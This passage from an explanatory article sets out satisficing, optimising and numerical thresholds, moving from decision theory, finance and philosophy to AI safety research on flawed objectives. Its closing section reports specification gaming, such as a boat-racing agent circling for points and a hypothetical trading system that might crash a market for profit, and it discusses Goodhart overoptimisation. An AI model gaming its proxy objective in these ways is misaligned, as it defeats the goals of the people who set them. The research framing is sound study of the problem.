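# Satisficing and optimising in AI systems, and the risks of numerical acceptability thresholds

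## What satisficing and optimising mean

To satisfice is to accept an option because it passes a set mark, without looking for the best one. That mark is an acceptability threshold, the number that an option, a decision or a whole system must reach, or stay under, to count as good enough. To optimise, or maximise, is to choose the option with the highest score on some measure. The political scientist Herbert Simon drew the distinction in the 1950s to describe how people and organisations decide. It also applies to automated systems that grant loans, match faces and answer questions, and to the people who decide whether those systems are fit to use.

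Suppose an office building has a camera at its door and a file of 500 staff photographs. Software compares the face at the door with a photograph and gives the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. Under a maximising rule, the software finds the highest-scoring of the 500 photographs and admits the person as that employee. Some photograph always has the highest score, so a stranger gets in as whichever employee they most resemble. Under a threshold rule, the software goes through the file in order and opens the door at the first photograph that scores 0.90 or more, or keeps it shut if none does.

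Under the threshold rule, the software now keeps most strangers out and often finishes well before the end of the file. But if two sisters work in the building and both their photographs score above 0.90 against either face, the software logs whichever sister comes first in the file, even when the other sister's photograph scores 0.98.

### Simon's account of search

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) explains the idea with the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so anything above it is satisfactory and anything below it is not. Simon raised the objection that a rational owner would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are very satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or reject each before seeing the next. When the $16,000 offer comes, the owner does not have a $25,000 offer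 and may never get one.

The owner therefore needs a figure to compare each offer with, which Simon called the aspiration level. The search ends at the first offer that reaches this level. The term comes from psychology, and *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces it to German research of 1931.

In a house sale, the market determines the order in which offers arrive. In other cases, the order in which options are considered depends on the chooser, and Simon admitted that no theory predicted it. A chess player who finds one forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another exists, and an observer cannot predict which mate the player will find. The same difficulty arises with the two sisters at the door.

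The aspiration level also changes, rising when the chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falling when they are hard to find. Fewer options pass as the level rises, while lowering it ensures that one eventually does. Simon described another response to failure, which is to keep the level fixed and look at more options, and he called choosers who tend to do this more persistent. The difference matters a lot for a safety threshold. Under Simon's model, a developer whose system keeps failing a test could either improve the system or lower the pass mark.

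Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, suggest that a run of offers can raise the owner's figure even when they fall just short of it, and that a run of low bids lowers it. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, turned Simon's account into an algorithm and ran it in a simulated organisation. As the managers' tasks became more interdependent, their aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes below zero, and they searched so intensely that the organisation risked instability. The simulation is evidence about the rule more than about real managers, but it gives a reason not to assume that a threshold which adjusts to experience will settle at a sensible value.

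### Why full optimisation was out of reach

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) listed what the classical model of rational choice requires. The chooser must know every alternative and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. The chooser must also be certain how to value those consequences, now and in the future, and be able to compare them all on one consistent scale. In 1955, Simon had found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

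Simon used chess to get a rough measure of the gap. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. He took two middle-game positions and looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, dropping a candidate when he found a reply that spoiled it. He needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. A player who searches this way only has to notice when a position changes from won to drawn, or from drawn to lost, and doesn't need a fine scale for rating positions.

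A chooser's limits are always relative to the task. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) recalls Simon's image of a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the chooser's abilities and the other is the structure of the surroundings. Adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, but not chess. Simon's 1955 paper dealt mostly with the chooser and left the surroundings to a sequel, published in 1956.

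Limited computing power is only one reason to satisfice. Simon once wrote of people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, but a door camera has enough computing power to check 500 photographs. Artinger and colleagues distinguish several kinds of situation that call for different treatment. Under risk, the chooser knows every possible outcome and its probability, and satisficing typically does worse than optimising. Intractable problems are well defined, but no person or machine can work through all the possibilities. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, as when planning a picnic, an example they borrow from the statistician Leonard Savage. Satisficing can do better than more complex strategies in intractable and uncertain situations. Faster hardware makes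 some intractable problems tractable but does little to reduce uncertainty.

Hardware does not supply a common scale either. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, with no way to convert one into another. Simon proposed a separate minimum, kᵢ, for each value i. An option passes if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where Vᵢ is how well it does on value i. A high salary then cannot make up for an intolerable climate. The owner of the door camera faces the same kind of comparison between letting a stranger in and leaving an employee out in the rain.

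### Where the threshold sits

Simon's house seller uses one number to decide both whether to accept an offer and when to stop searching. In automated systems these two uses are separate, and people add a third.

A threshold can be part of how a system chooses its actions. The 0.90 threshold at the door is one example. A quantilizer also uses this kind of threshold, since it picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions.

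A threshold can also be part of a stopping rule, which determines when to end a search, a training run or a round of safety work. Engineers might train the face-matching software until it makes errors on fewer than one per cent of test photographs, and then stop. A system trained this way may still maximise every time it acts.

Finally, people can apply a threshold when they decide whether a system is safe enough to use. The building's manager might install the camera if trials show that it admits no more than one stranger in 1,000. The manager is then satisficing, whatever rule the software follows.

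Evidence about one of these places does not automatically apply to another. A regulator can learn little about where to set a pass mark for licensing from an experiment in which a software agent behaves better with a capped goal. A well-chosen pass mark also does not make the licensed system any less of a maximiser.

### Three rules that resemble satisficing

People often confuse satisficing with other rules that also contain a limit or a target. The house seller can follow any of these rules, but they differ in how much the seller must know beforehand.

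| Rule | What the seller does | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising | Collects every offer and takes the highest | All the offers |
| Satisficing | Takes the first offer of $15,000 or more | The mark |
| Optimising with search costs counted | Waits as long as the expected gain from another offer exceeds the cost of waiting | The odds of each future offer, and the cost of waiting |
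| Optimising under a constraint | Takes the highest offer from a buyer who can pay by June | All the offers, and who can pay by June |
| Maximising the chance of reaching a target | Picks the method of sale most likely to bring $15,000 or more | The odds under each method |

Optimising that takes search costs into account is the hardest kind to tell apart from satisficing. In 1961 the economist George Stigler showed that someone buying a second-hand car should search until one more search would cost as much as it is expected to save. Simon had already done the equivalent calculation for the house. His lecture dates it to 1956, but it appears in the appendix of the 1955 paper. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect from refusing and waiting for later offers. A seller who has worked out this price looks just like a satisficer, since both take the first offer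 above a set figure.

An optimiser and Simon's satisficer differ in how they set the minimum offer they will accept. The optimiser calculates it, which requires nearly complete information about the probability of future offers. The satisficer starts with a high minimum and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

Some optimisers reply that satisficing is therefore only a minor variation on the theory of optimal search. Callebaut answers with an argument from the economist Sidney Winter. To search for exactly the right length of time, a decision-maker must first learn the relevant probabilities and identify the right search procedure, which also uses up limited time and information. Trying to optimise that task raises the same problem again, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Savage's example of this old difficulty in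 decision theory, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. Under the strict theory, the person should compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

The regress argument is a good objection to the claim that satisficers secretly optimise, but it does not show that they choose differently from optimisers. Simon conceded that in the long run a chooser whose aspiration levels adjust might make the same choices as an optimiser who counts search costs. The practical difference is that someone who has calculated a threshold, rather than merely adopted it, can defend it by arguing that finding anything better would not be worth the search.

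Optimising under a constraint is common in machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, whose designers maximise its accuracy while holding its false positive rate and running time to set levels. The encyclopedia calls this a hybrid because the designers satisfice on the limits and optimise on accuracy. Simon made the same distinction within linear programming, where planners distinguish a feasible plan, which stays within the available labour and steel, from the optimal one. If planners require only that the pay-off exceed some amount, that requirement becomes another limit, and they can stop at any plan that meets them all. If they must maximise the pay-off, they have to keep searching for the best permitted plan, which in linear programming lies at the edge of what the limits allow. A safety limit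 on a maximising system therefore rules out some options, but the system still maximises among the rest.

An agent that maximises the probability of reaching a target is still a maximiser, even if the target is modest. It prefers a 99.9 per cent chance of getting $15,000 to a 99 per cent chance, whatever else the extra certainty requires. A satisficer with a threshold of 99 per cent stops looking for more certainty once it finds an option that meets the threshold.

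### Proxies, false positives and residual harm

All these rules require something to score. In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. They couldn't measure how much a dollar spent on either benefited the city. So each side judged spending by a more immediate goal that it could connect with its actions, either maintaining the playground as a green space or running it as a social facility.

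Such a stand-in is a proxy, a measure that a system is scored on in place of what people want. At the office door, the similarity score is a proxy for identity. Proxies affect both maximisers and satisficers, since a stranger's face can score 0.95. Simon described how a proxy affects a maximiser, using a factory production planning scheme he had helped to design. The scheme assumed that all costs followed a simple quadratic curve, which made the best plan easy to compute. That plan was optimal under the simplified equations but at best satisfactory in the factory.

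A false positive is a case that a system flags or matches wrongly, such as a stranger whom the camera mistakes for an employee. Suppose the camera exactly meets the manager's standard, admitting one stranger in 1,000, and 50 strangers stand in front of it each day. About 18 will get in over a year. If a company installs the same camera in 1,000 similar buildings, about 18,000 will get in, even though every camera meets the standard. Residual harm is the harm that remains after a system has passed its threshold. Here it includes any harm those intruders do. It also includes the trouble caused to employees whom the camera fails to recognise, which the manager's test did not measure.

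A threshold may reduce harm or only mark the point where people stop counting it. The software's 0.90 threshold reduces harm by keeping out strangers whom the maximising rule would have admitted. The manager's limit of one in 1,000 protects the building only if it leads the manager to reject a worse camera or the supplier to build a better one. If the camera would have met the limit anyway, the same 18 people get in, and the certificate gives the manager no reason to look for them.

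## What decision theory shows about thresholds

Decision theory studies how to choose between options, especially when their outcomes are uncertain. It shows that when looking for options takes time or other resources, stopping at a good enough one can be the best possible policy. But an agent whose only goal is to reach a target may take reckless gambles, and a limit on the probability of a large loss does not limit how large that loss can be.

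### Stopping as the best policy

Suppose a program plans delivery routes by generating them one at a time and scoring each between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. It can stop at any point and use the best route it has found. Generating routes takes computing time, so the program's net result is the score of the route it uses minus 0.02 for every route it generated.

If the best route so far scores r, another route helps only if it scores higher. The expected gain from one more look is therefore E[max(X − r, 0)], where X is the next score and E stands for the average over all the scores that might come up. This gain shrinks as r rises. Under Stigler's rule for the car buyer, the program should stop once this gain falls to the cost of a look, c, so the best threshold is the r that solves

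E[max(X − r, 0)] = c

For evenly spread scores, the left-hand side equals (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives r = 0.8. One route in five scores above 0.8, so the program generates five routes on average, and the one it accepts has an average score of 0.9. The five looks cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Average number of routes generated | Average score of the accepted route | Score minus computing cost |
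|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first route) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A slightly wrong threshold loses little value here, but searching for a near-perfect route uses up more value than any route can provide. The threshold rule also beats a program that generates a fixed batch and keeps the best route, because that program generates the whole batch even when the first route is excellent. The best batch size is six, which gives a net value of about 0.74 after subtracting the search effort.

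The best threshold depends on the cost of generating each route. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the program generates 50 routes on average. A threshold that made sense on old hardware can therefore be too low on new hardware, even though the routes haven't changed.

The experimental study *When and How to Satisfice* points out that search models specify when a decision-maker should stop looking, but not when to satisfice in the first place.

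Another reason for computer scientists to give up on guaranteed optimality is that it can take too long. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) considers programs that search for the shortest sequence of moves to a goal. To guarantee the shortest path, a program must find it and verify that no shorter one exists, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A robot with eight hours to deliver parcels around a large office building could spend all eight planning its route.

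The difficulty remains even with unlimited time if the user still prefers a quicker answer. Hansson and Mayer counted computing time as part of a solution's quality. By that measure, the best solution comes from a program that examines only the steps on the best path, since examining anything else adds time. But such a program couldn't know that no better path existed, and the time spent checking would make its solution worse than the best.

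Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a price on deciding. Their agent starts with some probability of taking each action, p₀, and shifts to new probabilities, p, after considering how much each action is worth, U. It chooses p to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The left-hand sum is the expected value of acting. The right-hand sum measures how far the agent's choice probabilities have moved from their starting values, and a higher β means a smaller penalty for moving them. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the agent is at first equally likely to choose either. At β = 0 it picks the better action half the time, at β = 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 about 99 per cent. It becomes a strict maximiser only in the limit as β goes to infinity and the penalty vanishes. The agent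 has no threshold, but it sometimes fails to pick the best action because it is making the best use of limited resources for deciding.

Often an agent can learn how good an option is only by trying it repeatedly. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) compares goals for such an agent. An agent that seeks the highest total payout must keep checking the machines that look worse, and the number of checks grows at least with the logarithm of the number of plays. An agent that accepts a shortfall of ε from the best machine, and a probability δ of being wrong, can finish after a finite number of plays. The minimum is proportional to (1/ε²) log(1/δ), so halving the tolerated shortfall quadruples it.

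Reverdy and colleagues also proved that their satisficing problems are equivalent to standard bandit problems with maximising goals. The two kinds of problem differ in how they measure failure, or regret. A maximiser's regret is the gap between the average payout of the best machine and that of the machine it chose. With a threshold M, regret is max(M − m, 0), where m is the average payout of the chosen machine. Every machine above M has zero regret, so the agent has no reason to switch from a machine that barely passes to one that pays far more.

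### How a target changes attitudes to risk

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target can behave very differently depending on where it stands relative to the target. Suppose an automated trader must end the day with at least 100 and has one trade left.

| Trader's holding | Safe trade | Gamble | Choice that maximises the chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Gain 10 for certain | 10% chance of gaining 20, otherwise lose 80 | The gamble (10% against 0%) |
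| 120 | Lose 10 for certain | 95% chance of gaining 100, otherwise lose 30 | The safe trade (100% against 95%) |

With 80 in hand, the trader accepts a gamble that loses 70 on average and will probably leave it with nothing. With 120, it accepts a certain loss of 10 and turns down a gamble that gains 93.5 on average. It makes both choices because its only criterion is whether it finishes with at least 100, so finishing with 99 is no better than finishing with nothing.

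The position of the target matters as much as the position of the agent. Hansson and Mayer described a choice between a solution that certainly takes 55 moves and a coin toss that gives a solution of either 10 or 90 moves. The coin toss averages 50 moves. If anything up to 60 moves is acceptable, the certain solution is the obvious choice because it rules out the 90. If the limit is 40, the certain solution always fails and the coin toss succeeds half the time. Reverdy and colleagues write that satisficing allows less risky decisions than maximising, but in this example that is true only when the limit is loose enough for the certain solution to pass.

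Having to reach a target can give a player a strong reason to gamble, as roulette shows. Suppose a player with 50 chips needs 100 and can bet only on red at a wheel with a single zero, where each bet wins with probability 18/37. Staking all 50 at once succeeds 48.6 per cent of the time. Betting one chip at a time, until the player has 100 or none, succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time, because the house has a small advantage on every bet and the player makes many more bets. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed in 1965 that bold play, such as staking all 50 chips here, gives the best chance of reaching a target in such a game.

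Simon's satisficer can avoid this trap because its aspiration level can fall. If a trader with 80 lowers its target to 90, it takes the certain gain of 10. Fixing the target prevents this adjustment, which is a drawback in trading but may be the purpose of a safety requirement.

Another remedy is to give the agent an objective that takes into account both the probability of reaching a target and the size of any shortfall, as *Goal-Driven Optimization* (Chen and Sim, 2009) proposed. An agent with this objective has a reason to prefer 99 to nothing.

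### What a limit on probability leaves out

Many safety rules limit the probability of a bad outcome. Suppose an insurer's software may accept any contract with at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 50. It accepts a flood contract with a 0.9 per cent chance of losing 10,000 and rejects a bicycle contract with a 2 per cent chance of losing 100. Yet the expected loss is 90 on the flood contract (0.009 × 10,000) and 2 on the bicycle contract (0.02 × 100), so the software accepts the contract with 45 times the expected loss.

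The rule would give the same answer if the flood contract could lose ten million, because once a loss exceeds 50, its size has no effect on the result. The insurer could exclude the flood contract by tightening the limit to 0.5 per cent. But the software would still accept a contract with a 0.4 per cent chance of a loss of any size.

Banks have long used a limit of this kind called value-at-risk, the amount that losses should exceed on no more than a set percentage of days, such as 1 per cent. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. One is that the risk of two portfolios combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value-at-risk can break this condition. Two independent flood contracts, each with a 0.9 per cent chance of loss, pass the insurer's rule separately, but a company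 holding both has a 1.8 per cent chance of losing at least 10,000 and fails it. The company can pass by putting each contract in a separate subsidiary.

A trader who optimises under a limit on the probability of large losses can make the worst losses larger. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who maximises expected utility under such a limit. The investor pays for protection against moderate losses but leaves the worst market conditions uninsured, because protection there is the most expensive. The limit allows this because those conditions are rare enough to fit within the permitted probability. When they do occur, the investor loses more than one who faced no limit. The model assumes an idealised investor with full knowledge of the market, so it shows which strategy is optimal under the limit but cannot measure how often real traders adopt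 it.

Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, made a similar change. It replaced value-at-risk at the 99 per cent level with expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level for calculating how much capital banks need against market losses. Expected shortfall at that level is the average loss over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. It is 3,600 for the flood contract and 80 for the bicycle contract.

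For losses that follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the two standards are almost identical. Value-at-risk at 99 per cent is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is 2.34. The change therefore matters when severe losses are more likely than the normal distribution implies. Expected shortfall is also harder to check, because it depends on the size of events that few records contain, and the committee kept value-at-risk for testing banks' models against their daily results.

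The flood contract is an argument against measuring only the probability of a large loss. It gives no reason to prefer a maximiser, because a limit on expected shortfall is still an acceptability threshold, and an insurer that ranked contracts by their chance of avoiding a loss above 50 would also put the flood contract first.

### Scores that contain errors

So far the agent has known the value of each option, or at least the correct probabilities. In practice it has only estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less value than estimated, even when the estimates are right on average.

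In a simple example, three options each have a true value of zero. The estimate of each contains an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is usually too high, and on average it overstates the true value by 0.85. The average overstatement rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

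*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general proof in a few lines. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate overshoots its own. The errors in the best option's estimate average zero, so the chosen option's overshoot must average zero or more.

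Real differences between options reduce the problem, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. Their original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the best option is chosen 92 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.21. The disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share errors, because a mistaken assumption that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect which option is chosen.

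A satisficer might seem to avoid the curse, since it doesn't look for the highest score. But it also selects on the score. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, identified the same systematic overvaluation when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. The size of the effect is easy to work out when scores are pure noise:

| Rule | Average number of scores read | Average overstatement of the chosen option |
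|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.54 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.24 |
| First above 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| First above 1 | 6.3 | 1.53 |
| First above 2 | 44 | 2.37 |

A satisficer that accepts the first score above 1 overstates the true value by about 1.53, almost exactly as much as a maximiser that takes the best of ten. The satisficer reads fewer scores, so for the same amount of searching its overstatement may be larger. Its advantage is that the overstatement depends on the threshold and stays at 1.53 however many options exist, while a maximiser's keeps growing as it examines more of them. This matters for machines, which can easily generate thousands of candidates.

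A score can overstate an option's value without leading to a bad choice. In this example every option is worth zero, so neither rule loses anything by its choice. The harm comes when someone relies on the score, perhaps by treating a system as safe because its score passed the threshold. The example also includes only random errors, and a score that rewards the wrong thing causes separate problems.

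Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically by combining it with prior beliefs. Suppose true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one, and the errors in the scores have the same standard deviation. A score of 2 then corresponds to a true value of only 1 on average, because half the variance in scores comes from error. Someone who wants an expected value of at least 1 should therefore require a score of at least 2. If the errors had a standard deviation of two, the required score would be 5.

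The adjustment also helps a maximiser. An option that scores 3 with the larger error has an estimated true value of 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 with the smaller error has an estimated true value of 0.75, so a maximiser that corrects for noise picks the option with the lower score. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, applied similar reasoning to companies. If managers can judge innovations only with error, and a random innovation would be worse than the status quo, they should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better than what they have. This threshold should be higher for more successful companies.

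All these adjustments rely on knowing how true values and errors vary. Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where these probability distributions come from.

### Satisficing when the probabilities are unknown

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) offers an answer for people who cannot supply the probabilities, using the example of a student choosing a college. The standard advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance, and pick the highest total. But the student may misjudge the biology department, may care about different things in two years, and cannot predict whether a favourite professor will leave. Putting probabilities on all this may only create false confidence.

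They recommended robust satisficing, in which the student first decides what would be good enough, then chooses the college that would still be good enough under the widest range of mistakes and surprises. Simon had defended satisficing mostly on the grounds that people can compute only so much. They thought robust satisficing was a better standard for rational choice in such cases even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation, because the outcome depends on things nobody can know.

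Ben-Haim, an engineer, had already developed a mathematical version called info-gap decision theory. In a simple form, an option has an estimated value v, a scale of error s and a required value q. Its robustness is

(v − q)/s

which measures how many multiples of s the estimate can be wrong by before the option fails. Suppose one college has an estimated score of 9 with an error scale of 3, and another has an estimated score of 8 with an error scale of 1. A student who requires a 6 finds a robustness of 1 for the college that scores 9 and 2 for the college that scores 8, and so chooses the lower estimate. If the student requires more than 7.5, the ranking reverses. A student who demands the full estimated score gets no robustness at all, since any disappointment would then mean failure.

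Ben-Haim's lecture notes describe conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, so a person can choose it without knowing the probabilities. In the college example, this holds if the errors follow a normal distribution and s is the standard deviation. The college that scores 9 then has an 84 per cent chance of reaching 6, and the college that scores 8 has a 98 per cent chance. Without such a condition, the more robust option may not be the more likely to succeed.

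#### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2010) argued that the theory's measure of robustness is a simple case of maximin. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed around 1940, is the rule of picking the option with the best worst case. Sniedovich also equated the robustness measure with the radius of stability, an older measure of how far a quantity can move from a given value before a system fails.

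A more damaging criticism concerns info-gap theory's reliance on a best guess. The theory measures how far the true value can be from that guess, in any direction, before a plan fails. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best guess is 10. A narrow plan works if the quantity is between 5 and 15, so it tolerates an error of 5. A broad plan works between 7 and 100 but tolerates an error of only 3, because it fails below 7. Info-gap theory ranks the narrow plan higher, even though it works over only a tenth of the range and the broad plan works over 93 per cent of it.

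Sniedovich's main criticism of the college paper, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), is that Schwartz and colleagues promised a choice that works in the widest set of circumstances but relied on a theory that finds one that works near a guess. They also recommended the theory for cases of radical uncertainty, when the guess is likely to be poor. Sniedovich added that the theory takes the "good enough" level as given, although choosing that level is the hard part. Setting a higher level always means accepting less robustness, and the theory doesn't determine how to balance the two.

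Ben-Haim maintains that info-gap theory is related to worst-case methods but different from them. An analyst using a worst-case method must first specify how bad things can get, whereas one using info-gap theory works out how bad they can get before the decision fails. In *Doing Our Best*, Ben-Haim (2012) argued more broadly that, under uncertainty, people should optimise robustness rather than performance. This answers the complaint that satisficers make do with less than they could have, since a robust satisficer is still maximising something. It doesn't justify the narrow plan, and Sniedovich is right on that point, although judging a plan by how much of the range it covers also assumes that every part of the range deserves equal attention.

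#### A version with data

When some data exist, the starting point need not be a single guess. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, considered a planner who wants low costs but has only a small sample of past conditions. The planner sets a target cost, τ, somewhat above the lowest cost achievable on the past data. The method then finds the plan with the smallest k such that

(expected cost under P) − τ ≤ k × (distance of P from the past data)

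for every possible probability distribution P. The number k measures the plan's fragility. A small k means that expected costs exceed the target only slowly as the future departs from the past.

Robust optimisation, the usual alternative, protects against the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the data, but not against distributions further away. Long and colleagues' method covers all distributions but allows larger overruns at greater distances. This partly answers Sniedovich's complaint about looking only near the estimate, though a plan can still do badly if the future differs greatly from the past.

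Long and colleagues tested the method on simulated investments. With 30 past observations, plain optimisation chose a portfolio whose average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases was supposed to be at most 0.10. On new data this loss was 0.25, an example of the optimizer's curse. Robust satisficing often had a lower loss in the worst cases than robust optimisation for the same average return. With 300 observations and the same limit of 0.10, the two methods performed about equally well.

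In another simulation, Long and colleagues planned stock for 20 shops from five past records of demand, then tested the plans on 10,000 new records. Robust satisficing produced lower average costs than robust optimisation, and lower costs in the expensive cases. Its results also changed more smoothly when the planner adjusted the setting. A manager can more easily set a limit of 5 per cent above the apparent minimum cost than choose an abstract distance between probability distributions. Long and colleagues did not rule out that robust optimisation would do better on some problems. Their results support using a modest target on one measure to leave room to maximise protection on another.

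The 2026 paper *Iterative Robust Satisficing* extends the method to neural networks. Its training procedure searches for a network that reaches a target performance on data like its training data, while minimising how fast performance falls as new data become less similar.

### Needless loss above the threshold

Robust satisficing gives up some performance in exchange for protection, but a plain satisficer may give up performance and get nothing in return. In the online essay *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Sniedovich asks why anyone should accept 4.25 per cent interest on a deposit when 4.75 per cent is available. Sniedovich also proves that any satisficing problem has an equivalent optimisation problem. The optimisation problem assigns a value of 1 to every option that passes the threshold and 0 to every other option, and the goal is to maximise that value. An option passes the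 threshold exactly when it has the maximum value of 1.

Sniedovich concludes that the debate is about style, and that people should argue about what to satisfice and what to optimise. But the proof also shows that a threshold ignores differences between acceptable options. If the threshold is 4 per cent, the equivalent maximiser treats 4.25 and 4.75 per cent as identical, and it would treat a machine that causes one death the same as one that causes ten if the limit is ten.

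Philosophers have argued over whether it can ever be right to choose the lesser of two available options simply because it is good enough. Michael Slote, in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), said that it can. In one of his examples, a person who has had a good lunch turns down a free snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. This goes further than Simon, whose house seller accepts a price because a better one may never come. In a reply published alongside Slote's paper, Philip Pettit agreed that people can have good reasons to satisfice as a policy, for example to save time and worry. But he argued that someone who has both options in front of them, and agrees that one is better, has a reason to take the better one and no reason to take the other.

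Slote applied the idea to morality as well as to private choices. Consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, seems to demand that people always do the most good they can. A threshold would make it less demanding, since an act would be permissible if its results were good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objected that every version of this view permits people to prevent good outcomes. Suppose that events will produce 100 units of well-being if a bystander does nothing, and that 80 is good enough. The bystander may then reduce the total to 80 for no reason, even if the missing 20 units represent a stranger's broken leg.

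One reply permits people to fall short of the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley considered and rejected this amendment. Someone who profits from harming others would have to sacrifice that profit to do better, so the amendment can permit the harm.

*Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell, 2019) moves the threshold from results to effort. On this view, morality can require only a certain amount of willpower, but a person must do at least as much good as any option within that limit would achieve. The bystander can leave the 100 units alone without effort, so reducing them to 80 is wrong. Someone who could produce 120 only through exhausting self-control has no duty to try. Chappell sets the limit at the effort a person must make to avoid blame, which depends on whether they show adequate concern for others. This blocks Bradley's example because a worse result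 is never acceptable when a better one is just as easy.

Optimal stopping has the same structure. The route-planning program stops at 0.8 because the likely gain from searching further is too small to justify the search. If it has already generated routes that score 0.85 and 0.95, the calculation does not justify using the 0.85 route. In both theories, the threshold limits the burden an agent must accept to improve the outcome, but the agent must still take any improvement that adds no burden. But Chappell's limit protects a person with finite willpower. A program has no willpower to exhaust, so the burden that justifies stopping has to fall on its developers, its users or the people it affects.

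## Theory of satisficing agents with flawed goals

Most of decision theory treats an agent's score as a fair measure of what people want, give or take some random error. AI safety researchers worry more about scores that leave something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit is a proxy for what the owner wants, and for most trades a higher profit is better for the owner, but the most profitable plan might wreck the market.

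Simulated agents often find plans of this kind. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a boat-racing program that got its highest score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Virtual creatures that evolved to move quickly grew large legs and fell over.

Satisficing appealed to researchers because they expected solutions that exploit a flawed proxy to have extreme scores. Suppose a trading agent needs a plan with an expected profit of $1,000 and stops at the first one it finds. It will probably settle on an ordinary trade, because far more ordinary trades than plans to crash the market would earn that much. This reasoning assumes that the proxy goes wrong mainly at extreme scores, and that the agent finds ordinary plans before strange ones. Simon's theory doesn't support the second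 assumption, since he admitted that no theory predicted the order in which options are found.

### When a higher score stops helping

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Its most worrying form is overoptimisation, in which an agent optimises a proxy so hard that outcomes get worse by the standard of what people want, while the proxy score still rises.

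How far an agent can safely optimise a score depends partly on how large the score's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an option and X is the error. With light-tailed error, such as normally distributed error, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. With heavy-tailed error, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but not negligible.

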